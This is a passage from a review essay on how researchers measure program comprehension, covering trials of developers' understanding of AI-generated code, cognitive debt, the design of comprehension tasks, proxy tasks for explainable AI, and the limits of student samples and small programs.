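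The fifth error in the unseen code also shrinks the measured difference, because it spreads the reading time over more possible finds. Most importantly, the shares of errors found and the total times, which don't depend on the formula, put the three conditions in the same order.

### Memory or understanding?

It is harder to tell whether people found the errors by understanding the code or by remembering it. Someone who typed `percent >= 50` earlier may notice at once that the 50 is now 51, without thinking about what the line does, but someone who has forgotten the line has to compare it with the description. When the researchers later asked how they had found each error, people said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the errors they found in self-written code and 34.3% of those they found in code produced with the model.

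We can use these figures to roughly estimate how much memory contributed. Of the 140 errors planted in self-written code, people found about 74 by remembering and 50 in other ways. In code produced with the model, they found about 38 by remembering and 74 in other ways. If we leave out the remembered errors, people found 76% of the rest in self-written code and 72% in code produced with the model, compared with 67% of all the errors in unseen code.

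This suggests that most of the advantage people had with code they wrote themselves came from memory. But the estimate relies on their own accounts of how they noticed each error, and they might have found many of the errors they attributed to memory anyway.

Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall, but argue that the result is still valid because memory and comprehension both affect how well someone can work on code. This argument is reasonable for errors that somebody introduces later, for instance when a colleague changes a line. It is less convincing for errors the model made when it first wrote the code, because there was no earlier correct version to remember. The advantage of self-written code may therefore be smaller for the errors that people most need to find in generated code.

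People also spent about ten minutes longer on the code they wrote alone, and the model's code may have been harder to read. Eight participants said that generated code differed from what they expected or would have written. Researchers could test whether the model's code was harder to read by giving each person's two solutions to a stranger. If strangers also found fewer errors in the model's code, the code itself would be part of the explanation.

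Oertel and colleagues also point out that writing code and finding errors in it may require different kinds of understanding. They used a convenience sample and a chat model, so the results may not apply to other developers or to agents that edit code directly. They think a stronger model could worsen the problem, because people would need to intervene less, or reduce it, because the model's code might be closer to what people expect.

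### Did people know what they didn't understand?

Before the error search, 33 participants rated how well they understood each of their two solutions, from 1 to 5. Twelve rated the self-written code higher, three rated the code produced with the model higher, and 18 rated them the same. Each extra point was associated with 19.6% less time per error (p = 0.041). In the assertions study, by contrast, participants' confidence did not predict who was right.

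Both findings can be true if the ratings distinguish between people better than between one person's two solutions. If a strong programmer gives both solutions a 5 and a weaker one gives both a 4, the ratings will track performance even though neither person reports a difference. The ratings also had little room to vary, because everyone gave their self-written code a 4 or 5.

People report a larger difference when asked about generated code in general. After learning the purpose of the trial, all interviewed participants agreed that they usually understand generated code less well than their own, though Oertel and colleagues note that they may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), about 64% of students agreed that they understand self-written code better, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Only 36% of the participants in the error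 search had rated their self-written solution higher.

Ratings can also miss a difference in effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read pieces of Java code with or without help from Gemini, a language model. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student had to press a button. People react more slowly when they have less attention to spare.

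Students reacted 11.2% more slowly with the model but rated their workload about the same. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, when they no longer had the model. Quiz scores were close to the maximum in both conditions, so the trial is better evidence about effort than about understanding.

### Cognitive debt

Oertel and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of cognitive debt, in which a team or programmer lacks understanding of the code. The term builds on Ward Cunningham's 1992 comparison of immature code to borrowed money, in which a team saves time now but loses time later.

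Researchers use the term "cognitive debt" in several ways. Some mean a decline in a person's mental engagement and skills, while Margaret-Anne Storey means a team's loss of shared understanding of its software. Oertel and colleagues define individual cognitive debt as a person not understanding a software system well enough for a specific task. By this definition, a developer can know enough to add a button but too little to find an error, so a measurement applies only to the task the researchers chose.

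In the trial, using the model saved about ten minutes of programming and added about 30 seconds to the error search. People who used it also missed more errors, about one more for every three people. Whether the time saved is worth the extra missed errors depends on how much damage a missed error would do.

The word "debt" also suggests a loss of understanding that builds up over time, which a single session with one-method programs can't test. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), survey respondents said they more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do when they program with AI. This is consistent with a growing loss, but it is a self-report and doesn't measure how much understanding they lost.

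### Quizzes about a library and an existing application

Other researchers have used quizzes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the developers had used Trio before, and half could use a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

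The developers who had used AI scored 17% lower on the quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), and were not significantly faster. The quiz was about the Trio library, not the code each developer had just written, although Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes the trial as testing whether people understood that code. A developer could understand every line of a generated solution and still not know about a Trio feature that the solution didn't use.

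Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. Resolving errors would improve their knowledge of Trio even if they ended up with the same code as the others. The quiz is therefore better evidence about learning a new skill than about understanding a particular program.

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), fifteen graduate students added two features to a 3,818-line sports web application that they had not written. They added the first without GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests and writes code, and the second with it. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the application, such as which file they would need to change, or what would happen if someone removed a block of code.

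Students passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores were 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without it (p = 0.59).

This is weak evidence that Copilot leaves understanding unchanged. If students' scores in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 2.3 marks to a gain of about 1.1. Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application. That familiarity may have raised their scores and hidden some harm, although tiredness could have lowered them. The questions were also about the whole application, and most of its code existed before anyone used Copilot.

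### Questions about people's own code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested people on code they had just produced. They asked 54 students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial compares two ways of using it.

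The students then answered 12 questions that a language model had tailored to their own code. They couldn't look at the code, apart from snippets shown in the questions.

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the names that appear in your code | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Choose which of two equivalent snippets is yours | 59% | 96% | < 0.001 |
| Identify the purpose of a snippet | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
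| Predict the effect of a change | 74% | 75% | 0.92 |

The largest difference was in how well students recognised their own code. On these questions, students who had used the agent did little better than the 50% they would get by guessing. But the two snippets do the same thing, so a student could understand both perfectly and still not know which one was in her program. The agent's users also had about 50% more JavaScript to remember.

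In another trial, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar difference in memory. Right after the session, 85% of students who had programmed without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. In a later test, 4% of the students without AI couldn't recall any line, compared with 41% of the ChatGPT users.

The questions about purpose are better evidence of a difference in understanding, because the relevant code was on the screen. In a typical question, students saw the function that draws the board and had to say whether it creates a blank board, changes the board's format, updates the display or saves the game. Students who had used the agent were wrong more than a third of the time.

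Puzzlingly, the same students did as well as the others at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy. Scores of about 75% left room for improvement, but students may have been able to answer from general knowledge. For example, one question asked what would happen if the label of a page element changed while the rest of the program still used the old label. Anyone who knows how web pages work can tell that the program would no longer find the element, even without understanding the rest of the code.

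Finally, all the students had to add features to their own program using only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, though the agent's users started with more complete programs. Balepur and colleagues estimate that this advantage roughly offset the agent users' poorer comprehension. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't assign students to different levels of comprehension, so other differences between students could account for part of the relationship between comprehension and performance.

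### Do different measures explain the different results?

The choice of measure seems to matter. In the trial by Balepur and colleagues, the same students were 37 percentage points apart on recognising their own code but only one point apart on predicting the effect of a change. This contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. The contrast between the purpose measure (23 points) and the change measure (one point) is less certain, because its margin of error is about as large.

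Comparing separate trials is harder because they also differ in their participants, tools and tasks. The 8.5-point difference in planted errors found could be smaller than the 37-point difference in recognising code because memory helps with only some of the errors, but the groups that Balepur and colleagues compared both used AI. Qiao and colleagues found no significant difference, but their results are compatible with a loss of up to about 15 percentage points, so they don't contradict the other trials, and we don't need a difference in measures to explain them.

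One finding was similar across the trials, whatever the measure. People who did more of the work themselves tended to score higher:

- Oertel and colleagues found that people took longer per error if more of their final code came from the model and if they had copied more of the problem description into their prompts.
- In the trial by Qiao and colleagues, the students who scored higher after using Copilot went from writing code to inspecting it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others.
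- Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. Average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 86%, and the highest belonged to people who generated code and then worked to understand it.

These comparisons are exploratory, and some groups were tiny. Shen and Tamkin's trial had 26 AI users, an average of about four per pattern. Better programmers may also choose to work more actively, in which case telling everyone to inspect their code more often might not help much.

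A trial could separate memory from understanding by testing the same people on the same code twice, immediately and several weeks later. It should include both planted errors and errors that were in the code from the beginning. If the difference in scores between self-written and generated code mostly disappeared once people had forgotten the text, it was mainly due to memory. If the difference remained, writing the code had taught people something about how it works.

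## Does a good test score prove understanding?

The earlier comparisons mostly judged ratings and reading times by whether they rose and fell with the number of correct answers on a test. This is reasonable only if correct answers indicate understanding, and people can answer correctly without much understanding in at least two ways.

### Right answers without much understanding

Mia and Ned, two invented readers of the five-line family program, both get full marks. Mia traces every query without noticing that p means "grandparent", while Ned recognises the relation, stops reading and answers from what he knows about families.

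Mia's method works because she can look at the program while she answers. A closed-book test would make the method harder to use, but the kinship trial showed students the program again beside the first question. As a compromise, White and colleagues left the code on the screen during the quiz but allowed only two to three minutes for four questions, so that people would have to read the code beforehand. A time limit like this restricts tracing, but slow readers also lose marks even if they understand the program.

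Another remedy is to ask a question that no single run of the program can answer. For example, if p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both true, must p(a,c) also be true? With no facts to look up, Mia has to see that p always covers two generations, so a and c are four generations apart and the answer is no.

To catch Ned, a test needs cases where the program and the familiar idea give different answers. The misprinted rule for grandfather would provide such cases, because it also holds for some grandmothers. Anyone who recognised "grandfather" and stopped reading would get questions about those grandmothers wrong.

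Some researchers remove the familiar clues instead. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. In 15 of them, the researchers forced people to read line by line, for instance by disguising names or deleting comments. The private names q1 and q2 in the kinship trial had a similar effect. Removing familiar names makes it harder for readers to rely on such clues, but it also leaves them little choice except to work like Mia, which worsens the problem her case illustrates.

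It isn't obvious that Ned should lose marks. Experienced readers rely on recognition all the time, and if the program computes "grandparent", his answers will be right. But his method is risky because a learned program may only resemble the familiar concept. CIGOL's "adjacent", for example, covered just two pairs of numbers.

### Understanding for a purpose

One reply to this argument is that no test can measure understanding in general, because people always understand a program well enough for some purposes and not for others. In *Source Code Comprehension*, Wyrich (2023) defines comprehension as a person's "intentional act and degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code". He adds that researchers can judge the degree by comparing the reader's mental model (their internal picture of the code) with the code itself, in light of what the reader wants to do. A complete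 picture isn't always the best one, since someone looking for a bug may do better to concentrate on the relevant part.

On this view, we can't say whether Mia or Ned "really" understands the program without first saying what they need it for.

Schmid and colleagues did specify a task, classifying new cases. Wyrich complains that most researchers never define comprehension, so it becomes whatever their tasks happen to measure. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* likewise notes that the task in a sense defines what "comprehension" means. Without another definition, nobody can object that a test fails to measure comprehension.

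A stated task is still much better than none. Wyrich imagines a museum visitor who looks at a printout of code on the wall for half a minute, notices some patterns, announces that he understands and walks on. Without a task, we cannot contradict him. If we asked him what the code returns for a particular input, he probably could not answer.

The definition of comprehensibility determines what a test score means, but how useful the score is depends on how closely the test resembles the reader's job. For example, if her job is to approve a program before a hospital uses it, her score for predicting the program's output could be accurate and still be little help in judging whether she would notice a dangerous rule.

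Wyrich separates three things a reader can infer: what the code does, what it should do and what its author intended. Questions about output test only whether the reader knows what the code does. What it should do is especially important for a machine-learned program, which can fit every training example and still be wrong about new cases. The author's intention hardly applies, since nobody wrote the rules. The closest substitutes are the training examples and the limits the designer placed on the search.

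### Six tasks for one program

The table applies six kinds of task to the family program. The last two columns give the likely results for Mia and Ned.

| Task | Question | Correct answer | Mia | Ned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an output | Is p(john,harry) true? | Yes | Right | Right |
| Change the input | Which one extra fact would make p(john,sam) true? | mother(mary,sam) or father(mary,sam) | Right | Right |
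| Find an error | p should mean "grandparent", but the third rule now reads `p1(X,Y) :- mother(Y,X)`. Which line is wrong? | The third rule | Right | Wrong, unless he reads the rules |
| State the purpose | What does p mean? | Grandparent | Wrong | Right |
| Modify the program | Make p hold only for grandmothers | `p(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), p1(Z,Y)` | Probably right | Uncertain |
| Recall it later | Write out the rules a week later | The three rules | Probably wrong | Probably right |

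The reader would see only the altered program in the third task, without being told which rule had changed.

Mia and Ned do equally well on the first two tasks, which are close to the seven questions in the kinship trial, so a comprehension score based on those questions can't distinguish them. Ned does better when asked for the purpose, and Mia does better when asked for the error. A total over all six tasks could hide these differences, so it is better to report the tasks separately.

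Every task has its own shortcuts. Mia could find the error by noticing that the variables in the third rule are in a different order from the second. In Oertel and colleagues' trial of generated code, people found many errors by remembering the original line. In the recall task, one person could learn the rules by heart and another could rebuild them from the word "grandparent", and both would get full marks.

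Modifying the program looks like the most demanding task, but a mistake is hard to interpret. Ned knows what a grandmother is and could still put `mother` in the second condition instead of the first, which would define a parent of Y's mother. The misprinted grandfather rule contains the same kind of slip, and the people who printed it certainly knew what a grandfather was.

The wording of one question can also give away the answer to another. Nobody can look for an error without knowing what the program should do, so Mia learns what p means from the error question. If the purpose question came afterwards, she would get it right. For this reason, *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* excluded candidate questions that revealed what the code was for.

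Written descriptions are also harder to mark than output questions, which have one correct answer. In the same trial, two researchers independently graded each student's summary from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled disagreements by discussion, but another team could have settled them differently.

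Some tasks may be common partly because they are easy to mark. The paper extended an earlier count of published studies to March 2026 and found 30 that asked people to work out a program's output and 25 that asked for a summary. Only nine asked people to find a bug, seven to recall code and four to extend it. The tasks most like checking or changing a program are therefore among the rarest.

The most common task, used in 37 studies, was to "answer comprehension questions", which could mean almost anything. When the researchers sorted 111 such questions, they found that 30 were about syntax, such as how many loops the code contains.

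### Checking what a test measures

Syntax questions seem to be a poor test of understanding. One of the eight Java methods in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* checks whether a project name is valid. The output question was what the method would return for the name "al_", and the syntax question was whether a constant called `MAX_NAME_LENGTH` appears in a condition. People can answer the syntax question by looking for the constant, without working out what the method does.

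The students' average time on output questions closely matched the experts' difficulty ranking. Their accuracy on syntax questions had a correlation of −0.37 with that ranking, so if anything, students did better on syntax questions about code the experts found harder. With only eight methods, this could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the syntax questions measured difficulty as the experts saw it.

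The experts' ranking isn't a direct measure of understanding either. Even after three rounds, the five engineers contradicted one another on four of the 28 pairs of methods. The researchers also didn't check the ranking against how well professional engineers could use or repair the code. The trial shows which student measures agree with expert opinion, but that opinion could be wrong in the same way as other ratings.

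Researchers can also find out what a test measures by asking people how they reached their answers. *A Facet-Based Perspective on Code Comprehension Task Design for Empirical Research* (Bartl, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) divides comprehension into three facets. Analytical thinking means working out what individual parts of the code do, abstract thinking means seeing how they fit into the whole program, and critical thinking means judging whether the code is correct, efficient and clear. Mia is strong in analytical thinking and Ned in abstract thinking.

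Bartl and colleagues wrote 12 tasks, linked each to one or more facets, and tested them on 34 people. Ten of the 12 needed revision. Many of the tasks that targeted several facets prompted mainly analytical thinking. In one, people read a loop with meaningless names and could either trace it step by step or recognise it as a familiar pattern. Their written explanations focused on individual elements, and many confused an item's position in a list with the item itself.

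A test that measures the wrong skill can lead researchers to a false conclusion. Bartl and colleagues give the example of a trial of a teaching method meant to improve abstraction. If the test measured only tracing, the scores might not change, and the researchers would conclude that the method had failed.

The facets are less firmly established. They come from sorting the tasks in earlier studies, and Bartl and colleagues don't claim that they are separate mental abilities. Nine of the 12 tasks targeted two or three facets, so a low score on one of those tasks doesn't show which kind of thinking went wrong. Bartl and colleagues report clear improvements after revising the tasks, but only eight people took the new version. Their practice of asking people to explain their answers is still worth copying, because Mia and Ned would explain the same correct answer very differently.

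A test can also change what people understand. In *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck compared novices and experts who had to document or reuse code. They examined people's situation models, which represent what a program is about rather than how its text is organised. Novices didn't form a strong situation model unprompted, but could when the task demanded it. A researcher who asks novices to explain a program may therefore find an understanding that the novices wouldn't have developed just by reading it. This is another reason to make the task resemble the reader's real job.

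Wyrich notes that only a few studies have compared comprehension tests to see whether they measure the same thing, and that most of these studies found no correlation between common measures. One explanation is that the measures capture different kinds of understanding, as with Mia and Ned.

Short tests are noisy, so even two tests of exactly the same ability can correlate weakly. If half of the variation in each set of scores is random noise, their correlation would be only 0.5, and in a small trial it could easily come out much lower. To tell noise from a real difference between abilities, researchers need to measure how consistent each test is, for instance by giving people two equivalent versions. Bartl and colleagues argue that there is little point in checking consistency before it is clear what a test measures. That is sensible for a single test, but without the check, a weak correlation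 between two tests is almost impossible to interpret.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Research on other readable models gives more direct evidence that people who do well on one task may not do well on another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants saw a model that predicted the prices of New York apartments from features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants could see how it calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result.

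Participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the workings of the model with two features were better at guessing its predictions, so they understood this model best by the usual test of comprehensibility. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than other participants did.

The model got the prices of some unusual apartments badly wrong. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes than people who saw only its predictions. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

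People who could see the workings may still have understood the model just as well. To notice a bad price, they also needed some idea of what apartments cost and had to consider whether the prediction was plausible. Someone can know exactly what a model will predict without questioning whether the prediction is right. But an organisation that wants people to catch a model's mistakes would have chosen the wrong display if it had tested only how well they could predict the model's output.

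Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of substitution in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. They ran two online experiments and a smaller study in which people thought aloud. In the proxy task, people saw an explanation and predicted what the AI system would decide about a meal's fat content. In the real task, they made the decision themselves with the system's help. The researchers compared explanations based on examples with those based on rules.

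The results of the proxy task didn't predict the results of the real one. People's trust in the system and their preference for it didn't predict how well they performed with its help, either. The study covered only one subject and two styles of explanation, so it shows that a proxy task can mislead, but not how often. Whether a meal is fatty is also one of the easiest decisions to test. Using a proxy task for a medical decision would be more worrying, since the gap between the test and the job is probably wider.

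Both studies used models that advise people on individual decisions, and neither asked people to learn a logic program. They are still relevant to the definition of comprehensibility because its test also measures prediction when people's answers are scored against the program's output. A person can get every question right without considering whether one of the rules is wrong.

### Who takes the tests, and on which programs

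Even a well-chosen task supports claims only about people and programs like those in the trial. The 95 experiments reviewed by Wyrich and colleagues had between 5 and 277 participants, with a median of 34. The participants were all students in 53.7% of the experiments and all professionals in only 9.5%.

A trial that splits 34 people into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. If everyone is tested under both conditions instead, and the two scores correlate at 0.5, the trial can reliably detect a difference half as large. Most of the experiments did this, but about a third of those neither randomised nor balanced the order of the tasks, so they had the same problem with practice effects as the kinship trial.

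Students may read code differently from professionals, as well as less skilfully. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* cites eye-tracking research in which novices read code in order, while experts jumped to the parts that mattered. The paper still concludes that researchers can keep testing students if they choose suitable tasks, because the students' times on output questions matched the professionals' ranking.

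That is good evidence for using students to find out which of two programs is harder, but it doesn't justify assuming that professional engineers would score the same. If 70% of students answer correctly, the figure for engineers could be 75% or 95%, even if both groups find the same programs difficult.

The problem is different for machine-learned programs, whose intended readers are often not programmers. The students in the kinship trial knew some Prolog. A chemist reading rules about chemical reactions would know much more about the subject but perhaps nothing about variables. She might do better than the students because she knows what the predicates mean, or worse because she can't read the notation. The students' scores don't show which is more likely, and testing a few chemists would be more informative than testing another hundred students.

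The choice of programs also limits the conclusions. The median experiment in the review used nine pieces of code. In 38 of the experiments, researchers wrote at least some of the code themselves, and only three used private code from industry. Researchers had good reason to keep programs simple, since participants must finish in time. But 12 experiments deliberately avoided unnecessary mental effort, for example by leaving out recursion or complex arithmetic. A similar policy would have removed ancestor, the program that students understood least, from the kinship trial.

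Small, tidy programs may also hide the effect of length. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The "Code" Back In "Code Comprehension" Study*, found that the number of lines in a method correlates strongly with earlier measures of comprehension. They suggest that differences in length may explain some results that researchers attributed to other features of the code. A trial that keeps length constant avoids this problem, but can't show whether its findings apply to programs ten or a hundred times as long.

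The kind of understanding that matters could change when a logic program grows from three rules to 300. Mia can trace three rules in her head, but tracing 300 for every query would take far too long. Ned can recognise "grandparent" at a glance, but a program with 300 rules may not match any single idea he knows. Each might need the other's method, which neither has a reason to use when tested on a five-line program.

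The most serious gap is that none of the 95 experiments examined whether comprehension affected anything else, such as how many faults people later catch or how safely they change a program. Researchers could start by giving output, purpose and error questions to people who are about to take responsibility for a learned program, then recording which of its wrong decisions each person notices over the following months. If scores on one type of question predicted this better than scores on the others, researchers could justify preferring that type without relying on anyone's opinion about what understanding is.
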